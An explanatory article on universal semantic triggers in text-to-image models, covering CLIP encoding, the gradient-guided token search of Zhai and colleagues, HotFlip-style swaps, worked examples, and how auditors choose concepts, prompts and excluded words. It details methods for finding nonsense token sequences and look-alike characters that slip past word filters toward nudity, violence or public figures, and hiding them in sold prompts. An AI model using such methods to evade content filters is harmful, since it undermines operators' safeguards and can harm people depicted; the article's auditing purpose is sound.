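# Universal semantic triggers in text-to-image models: finding them by gradient search, measuring their effect and auditing for them

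## What a universal semantic trigger is

A universal semantic trigger is a short, apparently meaningless sequence of word fragments that shifts a text-to-image model's images toward one chosen concept, whatever prompt a user adds it to. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, turn a written description, the prompt, into an image. In *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these sequences and introduced a method for finding them automatically and a measure of their strength.

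Adding "oil painting" to the front of the prompt "a man helps a woman on a bike" makes the model return a painted man, woman and bicycle. A trigger for oil painting has much the same effect, but uses a few tokens that mention neither oil nor paint. Zhai and colleagues searched for triggers for seven target concepts. Oil painting and snow are harmless, but the operator of an image service may want to block others, such as nudity and bloodshed. A trigger may contain no forbidden words, so a filter that scans prompts for them may miss it. Anyone who has to check an image generator before release therefore needs to know whether such triggers exist for that model and how strongly they act.

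### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Every trigger consists of entries from that list. Many image generators use the text half of a model called CLIP as their text encoder. CLIP's list has 49,152 entries, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model. The list comes from byte-pair encoding, which gives common words their own token and splits rare or invented words into pieces. The tokenizer can therefore process gibberish, which it turns into a longer row of fragments. OpenAI's published code, *CLIP*, allows 77 positions per text by default, including one for a start marker and one for an end marker.

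A lookup table then gives each token a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. In the base size of CLIP's text encoder, an embedding has 512 numbers. To keep the example simple, suppose it has only two, and that the table holds (4, 3) for "snow", (3, 4) for "winter" and (4, −3) for "beach". The vectors for related words, such as "snow" and "winter", point in similar directions. From here on, the system works only with the vectors.

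The text encoder turns this row of separate embeddings into a row of vectors that depend on context. In CLIP, the vector at each position depends on that token and all the tokens before it, so "bark" gets a different vector after "birch" than after "dog". A few odd tokens at the front of a prompt can therefore change the vectors of every word after them. Stable Diffusion uses the whole row, including the padding, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. CLIP, by contrast, uses only the vector at the end marker when it compares a text with a picture.

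In the last stage, Stable Diffusion's image generator starts from random noise in a compressed form and removes the noise step by step, using the text vectors to guide every step. A decoder then expands the result into an image. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so researchers who keep the seed and change only the prompt can attribute the difference between two images to the prompt.

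No stage of this pipeline rejects nonsense. *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*, a June 2022 essay in The Conversation, pointed out that DALL-E 2 cannot reply that it does not understand, so it always produces a picture. The generator can also make pictures from vectors that no prompt produced. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the text vectors of two nouns and fed the result to Stable Diffusion. The midpoint between "calf" and "cave" can yield a calf in a cave. They tried 1,000 random pairs of nouns in varying proportions, with ten images per pair. Among the pairs mixed half and half, 62% gave at least two images that showed both concepts. The generator can therefore use vectors that lie between familiar meanings, which a trigger requires.

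### Similarity, gradients and CLIP's shared space

To say that two vectors "point in similar directions" one needs a number, and the usual choice is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Every vector in the toy table has length 5, so "snow" and "winter" score (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96, while "snow" and "beach" score (4×4 − 3×3) / 25 = 0.28. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

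CLIP extends the comparison to pictures. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to move each picture's vector closer to that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. A photograph of snow and the words "a photo of snow" should therefore lie near each other in a shared space. In an example OpenAI provides with the code, CLIP compares a picture of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and assigns them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%.

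Those probabilities exaggerate the separation because the code multiplies the cosine similarities by 100 before converting them. Working backwards gives a gap of only about 0.055 between the similarities for "a diagram" and "a dog". The similarities themselves are also low, but in this field even a good match usually has a CLIP similarity far below 1. Matsuhira and colleagues put the boundary between matching and mismatching image-text pairs at 0.15 in their setting.

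A search can use a gradient to decide which way to move. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in a vector, and each slope is the rate at which some result changes as that number changes. In the earlier example, "beach" is at (4, −3) and its similarity to "snow" is 0.28. If the aim is to raise that similarity, increasing the first number by 0.1 adds about 0.011, and increasing the second by 0.1 adds about 0.015. The gradient is roughly (0.115, 0.154), so increasing the second number has more effect. A search over tokens can't make such small changes, because no token in the list lies at (4, −2.9), but the gradient still shows which listed tokens lie in a promising direction.

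Gradient search requires white-box access to the text encoder, meaning access to its weights. Zhai and colleagues assume this access for the text encoder but for no other part of the image generator. This assumption is modest because developers mostly use ready-made text encoders from public releases, which anyone can download.

Text-to-image models have changed which text encoders they use over the years. Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which Zhai and colleagues ran their main experiments, uses a single CLIP encoder, and SDXL uses two. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) counts three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, two in FLUX and four in HiDream-I1, including large language models such as T5-XXL and Llama. *i1* (2026), a recipe for an openly documented generator, returns to a single strong encoder from the T5Gemma family, after comparisons in which one good encoder did better than a combination. It is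 unclear how much difference these larger encoders make. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) found that image generators often don't use the richer information such encoders provide. Still, a result for one CLIP encoder from 2021 does not automatically carry over to a model with a different encoder.

### The definition and its three claims

Zhai and colleagues write a prompt of n tokens as X = x₁ … xₙ and a trigger of k tokens as Tₖ = t₁ … tₖ. Inserting the trigger at position m gives a new prompt:

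X′ = x₁ … xₘ t₁ … tₖ xₘ₊₁ … xₙ, where m can be anything from 0 to n

With m = 0 the trigger stands in front, with m = n at the end. If "a man rides a bike" counts as five tokens, a three-token trigger at m = 2 gives "a man t₁ t₂ t₃ rides a bike". Call the image from the old prompt I, the image from the new prompt I′, and the target concept B. The definition then requires that

I′ = I ⊕ B

where ⊕ stands for combining the content of the original image with the target concept. The symbol is shorthand for an idea, since nobody can compute it, and the equation sets no threshold for how much snow is enough or how much of the cyclist has to survive. It does exclude something, though. A sequence that swaps the cyclist for an empty snowfield fails the definition, however convincing the snow.

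The name "universal semantic trigger" bundles three claims, and a sequence can satisfy one of them and fail another.

A universal trigger has to work on any prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, so the evidence has to come from held-out prompts, which were not used in the search. Zhai and colleagues searched with 1,000 captions from one dataset and tested with 1,000 from another, all about people. Their results therefore support universality over descriptions of people. Extending the claim to other subjects, such as teapots or mountain ranges, would need more evidence.

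The claim that a trigger works at any position needs its own test, and there is some reason to doubt it because CLIP processes a prompt from left to right. A trigger at the end cannot alter the vectors of the words before it; it can only add its own vectors and change those of the end marker and the padding. Zhai and colleagues moved their triggers around and found that they kept an effect, though generally a larger one at the front or in the middle than at the end. The claim therefore holds in the sense that a trigger still has some effect wherever it is placed.

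The claim that a trigger looks meaningless to readers has the least support. Zhai and colleagues excluded from the search any words that a related-words website associates with the target concept, such as "canvas" for oil painting. Participants in their user study compared pictures, so the study didn't test whether people could guess the concept from the finished trigger. A Swedish reader can also understand a fragment that means nothing to an English reader.

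### Suffixes for one prompt, and backdoors

A sequence fitted to a single prompt can look exactly like a universal trigger on paper. Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, state the single-prompt problem very cleanly, although their purpose is auditing and they attack nothing. They start from one prompt x and a set of images that came from it, and look for the token sequence c that makes

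the average, over those images, of cos(text vector of x followed by c, image vector)

as large as possible. The aim is to recover what the images contain and the prompt leaves out. No second prompt enters the formula, so c is free to lean on the particular words of x and may do nothing anywhere else. An adversarial suffix made for one prompt has the same limitation. SGS, the gradient-guided search of Zhai and colleagues, adds up its error over many prompts instead, and a sequence that helps with only one of them scores badly.

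Backdoors differ in origin because someone has altered the model or its training data so that a certain input produces a certain response. In an example Zheng and Fang take from Naseh and colleagues, the prompt "President is writing a speech for the nation" reliably produces a president in a red tie, which the prompt never mentions, while unrelated prompts produce normal pictures. The input that activates a backdoor need not be a fixed string. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to meaning, so paraphrases of the same sentence are meant to work equally well.

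A universal semantic trigger exploits associations that the text encoder learned in ordinary training, so it requires no tampering. Comparing the model with a clean copy would not reveal the trigger, because the clean copy responds in the same way. Triggers and backdoors can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and a search for triggers might well find a backdoor, which is one reason backdoor detection is a related problem.

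### Where the idea came from

Signs and subtitles in pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, usually came out as gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used this gibberish as prompts. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the picture contained the strings "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they used these strings as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs, and a sentence in which the bird phrase was "eating" the bug phrase produced some pictures of birds eating bugs.

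Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the bug phrase produced bugs in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. In some styles, the bird phrase produced flying insects. They also reported that much of the gibberish gave no consistent result and that finding a good string took many attempts. They later presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop.

Most of the criticism was aimed at the phrase "secret language", which Daras had used on Twitter. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, argued that words in a real vocabulary should keep their meaning in longer prompts. Sankaran (2022) reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* that when Hilton added "3d render" to a prompt, he got sea-related things instead of bugs. Daras and Dimakis had also asked for two whales talking about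 food and received a string that produced seafood when used as a prompt. When Hilton repeated the experiment, the whales' text read "Evve waeles", according to IFLScience's *Text-to-image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims*. He took this for nonsense or a garbled "whales". Daras answered with another example, "tiboer", which produced sports images roughly four times out of ten. Hilton conceded the point on the bird phrase, which returned birds every time.

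Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, ran that phrase through CLIP's tokenizer and found that it shares initial tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. DALL-E 2 may have learned to associate those fragments with birds from captions that contained Latin names. The Conversation gave a similar explanation but noted that it left some results unaccounted for. Deleting single characters from a gibberish word changed the pictures in quite specific ways, and two gibberish words often failed to combine.

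Millière then used this explanation to construct prompts. "Macaronic" prompting joins pieces of words for the same thing from several languages. For example, DALL-E 2 draws birds for "uccoisegeljaros", which combines *uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*. "Evocative" prompting only imitates the look of a class of words, so "Woldenbüchel" produces a German or Austrian village. The invented words also worked inside English sentences, with some success. They did not always produce the same subject in a different model. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in the smaller DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", made from the same ingredients, produced butterflies in both. The evidence consists of sample images without success rates, but the examples are numerous and the mechanism is plausible. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) likewise found that invented words resembling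 English ones can produce pictures of the corresponding objects.

The 2022 exchange lacked a baseline for how consistent the images from arbitrary nonsense strings are. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) provides one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser generated 16 images for each of 354 strings and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in CLIP's space, out of all 5,664 images, came from the same string.

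| Type of string | Number of strings | Average share of images with a neighbour from the same string |
|---|---|---|
| Known words ("goblin", "mushroom" and the like) | 4 | 0.672 |
| Invented words from English sound clusters such as cr- and -oid | 200 | 0.371 |
| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 |
| Random consonants | 50 | 0.141 |

If the strings had no influence, the share would be about 0.003. Even random consonants average far more than that, mainly because of a few very consistent strings, since at least half scored zero. A consistent picture from a meaningless string is therefore weak evidence that the string is special, so any test has to include a random-token baseline, in which random tokens replace the trigger.

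Fraser attributes the advantage of the invented words to sound symbolism. It seems at least as likely that much of the advantage comes from real words inside them. Fraser did not count "crashor" as a success because it contains "crash", but accepted "crashax", which also contains "crash". "Skogum" produced images of forests because *skog* is Swedish for forest.

Changing a single character can also alter the images, without a whole invented word. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, has separate entries for the Latin A and the Greek Α, which look identical on screen. When the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" began with a Latin A, DALL-E 2 produced cities in various styles. Replacing that letter with the Greek Α produced traditional Greek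 architecture, and two of the pictures resembled Athens. Replacing it with the Scandinavian Å produced cities by the water.

Struppek and colleagues also went further than the earlier work in locating the cause. CLIP's text encoder places characters from different scripts in separate regions of its vector space. Adding the difference between the vectors of Latin and Korean characters to the vector of an ordinary English prompt produced the same kind of cultural shift without changing the text. In a statistical test, they found significant associations between characters and cultures for all five scripts they tried in CLIP, but none in a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages. This is good evidence that the text encoder is responsible, at least for look-alike characters.

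These discoveries were all made by hand, which limited the concepts they could cover. Researchers could not choose which concepts gibberish subtitles would represent, and no alphabet is associated with oil paint. Zhai and colleagues asked whether a program could start from a chosen concept and find a meaningless token sequence for it. Daras and Dimakis had already suspected that CLIP's text encoder gives their bird phrase a vector close to that of "bird", and suggested that white-box attacks on the encoder could produce more such phrases. Zhai and colleagues followed this suggestion by adapting a gradient-guided search that Wallace and colleagues had used on language models in 2019.

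## Choosing the concepts, prompts and excluded words

Before starting a search, an auditor has to choose the concepts to look for, the prompts to use and the tokens to exclude. The right choices depend on the threat model, a description of who might use a trigger, for what purpose and with what access to the system.

### Who would use a trigger

Zhai and colleagues assume the attacker is a user of the image generator who adds a trigger to a prompt to get past a text filter, obtains a picture the operator wanted to prevent, and spreads it online.

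An obvious objection to searching for triggers is that someone who wants snow can type "snow". This also works for a forbidden concept if the user runs the model locally without a filter. Zhai and colleagues include local models in their scenario, and for those the objection seems right.

The operator of an online service may block the words that openly name a concept, so a trigger that avoids those words has some use. How much depends on the service, since a filter that inspects the finished picture could catch the concept whatever words produced it. There are also easier ways around a word filter. In an invented dialogue in *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report for industry and public authorities, an image service refuses a request for a picture of the Secretary of State for Health smoking. The user then asks for a picture of "my brother Tom", who looks exactly like the Secretary, and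 gets it.

Someone else may also put the trigger into the prompt without the user's knowledge. Struppek and colleagues suggested that the supplier of a prompt-writing tool or a prompt database could slip look-alike characters into other people's prompts, harming those people or the model's reputation. This could also happen through prompt marketplaces. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists PromptBase, PromptSea and PromptHero as examples, and cites a price of 15 dollars for a single neon-portrait prompt. Buyers can change a prompt's subject and keep the rest, which carries the style they paid for, as *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) explains. A trigger hidden among the style words would remain after that edit. Applications also often add their own text to a user's prompt, according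 to *Generative AI Models*, so users may never see the full prompt that the generator receives.

Universality matters most in this scenario because the seller of a prompt doesn't know which subject the buyer will fill in. A user who wants to evade a filter knows the whole prompt and can use a suffix fitted to it. Zhai and colleagues did not test covert insertion, and Struppek and colleagues describe a possibility rather than an actual incident. The nearest evidence concerns backdoors. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), researchers hid malicious behaviour in LoRAs, small add-on files that people share to adapt an image model, and got them past the scanners of sharing platforms. Tampered material can evidently spread through these platforms, although a file of weights is much harder to inspect than a line of text with four odd tokens.

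Triggers are also worth looking for when no attacker is involved. If a few tokens with no apparent connection to snow reliably produce snow, the prompt is a poor guide to the picture, and a developer who tests only sensible prompts will miss part of the model's behaviour. This is probably the strongest of the replies for an audit before release. However, it shows only that the model has a fault, and how much the fault matters depends on the concept.

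### Seven target concepts

Zhai and colleagues sort their seven targets into three classes:

| Class | What belongs in it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Content that is harmful in itself | Nudity; blood and violence |
| Sensitive | Neutral content that can do harm in some contexts | White people; Black people; Donald Trump |
| Harmless | Styles, weather and the like | Oil painting; snow |

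Word filters work poorly for the sensitive class because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, blocking every mention of an ethnic group or a politician would severely limit the generator. If the operator allows those words, users can type them directly, and the main remaining risk is that someone other than the user inserts the trigger. An auditor needs the harmless targets to check that the search works at all, and can safely publish the resulting triggers so that others can repeat the test.

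Estimating what share of concepts is vulnerable takes a random sample, because seven hand-picked targets can show only that triggers exist for some concepts. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, drew 400 target classes at random from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class they searched for a four-token prompt that made Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce it in most of five images. The better of their two search methods succeeded for 18.5% of the classes, even though it could use any token, including the class name. The low rate therefore reflects the difficulty of the search more than the safety of the model. Likewise, an audit that finds no trigger for a concept may have missed one.

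### Writing the explicit prompts

Each caption used in the search needs a counterpart that names the target concept openly. Zhai and colleagues produce these explicit prompts with simple rules. For style and weather they put a phrase at the front or the end of the caption. For a public figure they substitute the name for a word that denotes a person. For the other targets they insert descriptive words before or after each such word. One caption then yields:

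| Rule | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original caption) | A man helps a woman on a bike |
| Prefix for oil painting | oil painting A man helps a woman on a bike |
| Prefix for snow | snowy winter A man helps a woman on a bike |
| Substitution of a public figure | A Donald Trump helps a woman on a bike |

The choice of rule affects the prompt's meaning. Applying the insertion rule to snow might give "A snow-covered man helps a snow-covered woman on a bike", and a search guided by that prompt would look for tokens that cover people in snow instead of tokens that change the weather.

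A universal semantic trigger has to keep the original content, so it helps to rewrite every caption rather than use a single target sentence for all of them. An explicit prompt that still mentions the man, the woman and the bike favours sequences that preserve them. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did use a single sentence, "a photo of" followed by the target object, together with a reference picture of that object, but its goal was to replace the old object with the new one.

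Another result from Yang and colleagues supports rewriting. They filled 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" and compared the text vectors of the 400 prompts. Prompts with different subjects could lie close together if they shared a template, so much of the similarity between two prompts comes from their common wording. When the search compares a caption containing the trigger with the explicit version of the same caption, that wording is the same on both sides, and most of the remaining gap is due to the concept. The result also means that two prompts can be close in text space and still produce pictures of different things.

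The explicit prompt also sets the top of the scale the auditor later uses to measure the trigger. If it barely brings out the concept, every trigger will look strong by comparison, so it makes sense to test the explicit prompts first by generating some pictures. "Oil painting" is a safe choice. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) uses it as an example of a style modifier, a type of phrase that consistently reproduces a particular style. Objects can be harder. Yang and colleagues report that simply adding the target object's name to the end of a prompt did not achieve the replacement they wanted.

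Some concepts, such as a gloomy mood, have no short phrase that fits every caption. A language model could rewrite the captions instead. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one to write neutral prompts and then rewrite them with a chosen bias, though it does this to compute a direction in the space of text vectors rather than to find tokens. But a free rewrite may change more than the mood. If the language model also moves every scene indoors, the search will look for tokens that do both.

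### Captions for the search and the test

Zhai and colleagues drew 1,000 search captions at random from the CC12M dataset and 1,000 test captions from MS-COCO. They used the same two sets for all seven target concepts, so they could not pick favourable captions for each one.

The two sources differ a good deal. CC12M consists of 12.4 million web images with their alt-texts, the descriptions that website owners attach to pictures. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues deliberately filtered these texts lightly (*Conceptual 12M*, 2021). The texts average 20 words but vary widely in length, and some are strings of hashtags. In about a quarter of them, a placeholder replaces a person's name. Two raters judged 100 of the texts and found that 76.6% fitted their image well.

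MS-COCO captions are much tidier because paid annotators wrote them following set instructions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, told the annotators to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details, proper names and guesses about what had happened before. A typical caption is "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it."

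These plain sentences are a harder test for a trigger found on messy web text than more captions from the same collection would be. A trigger that still works on them does not depend on hashtags or placeholders. The test set is still narrow in other ways.

The prompts are restricted to people partly because the rules of insertion and substitution need a word for a person. The oil painting and snow targets don't need one, because their phrase goes in front of the prompt, so an auditor could easily add prompts without people to the held-out set for these two targets. Maus and colleagues put tokens in front of "a picture of a mountain" and "a picture of the ocean", and some of the tokens changed the subject of the picture. This shows that added tokens can affect a scene without people, but the search used those particular phrases, so it is still unknown whether a trigger found on prompts about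 people would do the same.

Captions in open datasets also differ considerably from the prompts users type, according to *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023). *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), a study of how Stable Diffusion users portray gender, examined prompts with a median length of 23 words and a maximum of 480. Users also add explicit style instructions, including the names of artists such as Greg Rutkowski, which MS-COCO captions never contain.

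Such prompts may well weaken a trigger. Struppek and colleagues kept their own prompts short and noted that the effect of a look-alike character can shrink or stop being visible as the prompt becomes more complex. A strong explicit detail, such as a celebrity's name, can also suppress it. A trigger for oil painting might similarly fail if the prompt asks for a sharp colour photograph. An auditor who expects triggers to arrive in purchased prompts should therefore include some of those prompts in the test.

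### Building the list of excluded words

Without any restriction, the best "trigger" for snow would probably contain the token "snow". To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues excluded words taken from a related-words website, but they do not state how many they took for each concept, so it is hard to judge how strict the restriction was.

Websites of this kind compile their lists automatically. Related Words' *Words Related to dead snow*, a page on a similar site, explains that one of the site's algorithms compares word vectors and another follows links in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. According to the page, the site sometimes gives odd results and has trouble with ambiguous words. For "dead snow", it returns the cast and director of a Norwegian zombie film and no words for winter weather. Dictionary lists need checking too. Merriam-Webster's *Related Words for snow*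 includes "blizzard" and "frost", but also "cocaine", "mountain" and "skiing". Merriam-Webster's *Related Words for winter* includes "summer", because the list collects words that appear in related contexts.

If the list of excluded words is too short, the search will return synonyms and related words, such as "blizzard" for snow, which tell the auditor nothing new. Yang and colleagues excluded the 20 tokens whose embeddings were closest to that of the target object, and their suffixes still often contained related tokens. A list that is too long makes the search miss real weaknesses. Suppose that "mountain" and two meaningless fragments together bring snow into every picture. Few operators would block "mountain", so this sequence would pass a filter, but a search that excludes every word on the dictionary's list, including "mountain", could never find it.

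The website lists words, whereas the search selects tokens. A rare word such as "snowmelt" may consist of several tokens, and excluding all of them could also remove a harmless piece such as "melt". If the pieces are left in, the search can reassemble the word. Yang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by allowing only tokens that are complete English words, but this also excluded the nonsense fragments that could form a meaningless trigger.

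Maus and colleagues tested tokens directly instead of relying on association. They ran each of the roughly 50,000 tokens through the generator on its own and excluded every token for which an image classifier gave the target class a probability above about 5%. For dogs, this should exclude "puppy" and "labrador", and also dog emojis, which a list of English words would miss. The test took so much computation that they limited this part of their work to 32 classes. Tokens that pass individually can also still suggest the concept when combined. One of their sequences for aircraft contains "pegasus" and "wwii", neither of which produced images that the classifier labelled as aircraft when used alone, although most readers would associate "wwii" with aircraft.

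The right length for the list of excluded words depends on the threat. An operator worried about users who evade a word filter should exclude exactly the words that the filter blocks, since those users can still type any other word. For triggers hidden in shared prompts, the list should cover whatever would make a buyer suspicious, which is usually much more. Running the search with both lists takes little extra work. If a concept yields a trigger only with the short list, the model seems to produce that concept only when the prompt contains a recognisable hint.

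### Access to the text encoder only

Zhai and colleagues assume that the attacker has access only to the text encoder's weights and does not know the test prompts. The second assumption fits a prompt seller, who cannot know how buyers will use the prompt.

Under these conditions the search takes little compute, because it compares only text vectors and never has to generate a picture. Yang and colleagues work under almost the same conditions. They use both halves of CLIP and run the generator only to check the result. That check is necessary because a sequence can move the text vector as intended and still have little effect on the image. These conditions don't hold for a service that keeps its text encoder secret. An attacker would then have to use triggers that transfer from another model or, like Maus and colleagues, search by only submitting prompts and looking at the pictures.

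A developer auditing its own model has all the weights, so it could give the search more information than an outsider has. Using only the text encoder limits the search to an outsider's access. If that search finds nothing, the developer has some evidence that an attacker with the same access would also fail, but it cannot conclude that the model has no triggers.

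## The gradient-guided search, step by step

In principle, a program could find the best trigger by trying every possible token sequence. The default vocabulary of OpenAI's CLIP has 49,408 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of a text. (The count is 256 higher than the CLIP paper's figure because the vocabulary contains its 256 basic symbols twice, once with an end-of-word mark. The copy of the tokenizer code in Towhee, a machine-learning library, shows this.) The other 49,406 tokens form about 2.4 billion sequences of two tokens, 121 trillion of three and 6 × 10¹⁸ of four.

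A computer that encodes a million prompts per second and tries each sequence on 32 prompts would need about 22 hours to test all two-token sequences, about 120 years for three-token sequences and six million years for four-token sequences. Excluding a few hundred words would hardly shorten the four-token search.

SGS starts from a random trigger and improves it by swapping tokens. This requires a score for how good a trigger is, and a quick way to estimate which swaps will improve the score.

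### Scoring a trigger without making a picture

The score is a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible. For a batch of N captions, Zhai and colleagues define it as

L = Σᵢ [1 − cos(e′ᵢ, êᵢ)], summed over i = 1 … N

Here e′ᵢ is the text encoder's vector for caption i with the trigger inserted, and êᵢ is its vector for the explicit prompt made from the same caption. If a trigger had exactly the same effect on the encoder as the words "oil painting", every cosine similarity would be 1 and the loss would be 0. Zhai and colleagues use batches of 32, so an average similarity of 0.75 gives a loss of 32 × 0.25 = 8.

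The explicit prompt stands in for the target image, so the program needs to compute the gradient only through the text encoder. Since the explicit prompts never change, it can encode them once and store the results.

The formula compares one vector per prompt, although Stable Diffusion uses a row of 77. Zhai and colleagues describe CLIP's output for a text as a single vector, which in CLIP is the one at the end marker. *STEDiff* (2026), a study of the text vectors in Stable Diffusion, found that the model produced similar images when it received only one end-marker vector instead of all the copies that fill the row, which is some evidence that this vector summarizes the prompt well. A single vector is also convenient because the two prompts often differ in length. If one prompt has a four-token trigger where the other has "oil painting", comparing them position by position would match "man"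 with the wrong word.

The sum favours universal triggers, because a sequence that exploits the wording of one caption improves only one of the 32 terms. Dividing the sum by 32 would give the average loss, which ranks triggers in the same order.

A low total does not guarantee that a trigger works on every prompt. Suppose one trigger leaves a loss of 0.25 on each of 32 captions, while another leaves 0.1 on 24 captions and 0.7 on the remaining eight. Both total 8, but the second trigger largely fails on a quarter of the captions. An auditor should therefore check the loss on each caption as well as the total.

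### Estimating the effect of a swap

Computing the loss for every possible swap would take one run of the encoder per token and caption. The gradient gives an estimate for all tokens at once. Let t be the embedding of the token at some position in the trigger, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to t. The first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, states that moving the embedding by a small amount d changes the loss by about d · g:

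L(t + d) ≈ L(t) + d · g

Replacing the token by another one with embedding t′ moves the embedding by d = t′ − t. The predicted change in the loss is therefore

(t′ − t) · g

SGS computes this number for every allowed token and chooses the token with the lowest value. The product t · g is the same for all candidates, so the program only has to compute t′ · g for each, which takes about 49,000 dot products.

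The idea comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by changing single characters. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. Changing *a* to *b* moves the 1 from one place to another, so the predicted change in the loss is the slope for *b* minus the slope for *a*. One forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes these slopes (the gradient), are enough to rank all possible changes. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

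SGS uses the same rule as HotFlip but in the opposite direction. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses a related search to study language models, notes that looking up a token in the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table. The slope for a token is therefore its embedding times g, and the difference between two slopes is t′ · g − t · g. Ebrahimi and colleagues choose the swap with the highest value to make the classifier err, while SGS chooses the one with the lowest value to make the triggered prompt match the explicit one.

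HotFlip changes one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended this method to universal triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They put the same tokens in front of every text in a batch, averaged the gradient over the batch and used the average to choose replacement tokens, then repeated this with further batches.

The goal of one experiment was to make a classifier of film reviews label positive reviews as negative. The search excluded words that express sentiment, started from "the the the" and returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. In the opposite direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered the accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

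The excluded words matter a great deal. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same reviews without excluding obvious words, and found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%. That is a larger effect, but it shows only that the classifier regards insults as negative. They also tried random words and kept those with the lowest loss, which lowered accuracy to 11.3%. The gradient search did only slightly better, probably because so many insults work that random sampling soon finds a few. For triggers that turn negative reviews positive, the gap was wider, with accuracy falling to 9.3% using the gradient and 20.3% using random words. The gap may be wider still when a search excludes the obvious words, but they do not report that comparison.

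SGS uses the replacement rule from Wallace and colleagues but changes the loss. A search against a classifier can aim for the label "negative", but an image generator has no labels, so SGS aims for the vector of the explicit prompt instead. SGS also starts from random tokens rather than a repeated "the".

### A worked example with two prompts

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current trigger token is at (1, 0), and the search may replace it with A at (0, 1), B at (2, 1) or C at (0, 0). The batch contains two prompts. The gradient is (0.9, −0.1) for prompt 1 and (−0.1, −0.3) for prompt 2, so the average is (0.4, −0.2).

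Switching to A moves the embedding by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The predicted change in the average loss is −1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.6. The same calculation for each candidate and each prompt gives:

| Candidate | Move | Predicted change, prompt 1 | Predicted change, prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| B (2, 1) | (1, 1) | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
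| C (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

A search using only prompt 2 would choose B, although B makes prompt 1 much worse. A has the best average and is the only candidate that should help with both prompts.

These are only predictions, and the true losses may differ. Suppose that the current average loss is 1.0 and that the program now runs the encoder on each candidate:

| Candidate | Predicted loss | True loss |
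|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 |

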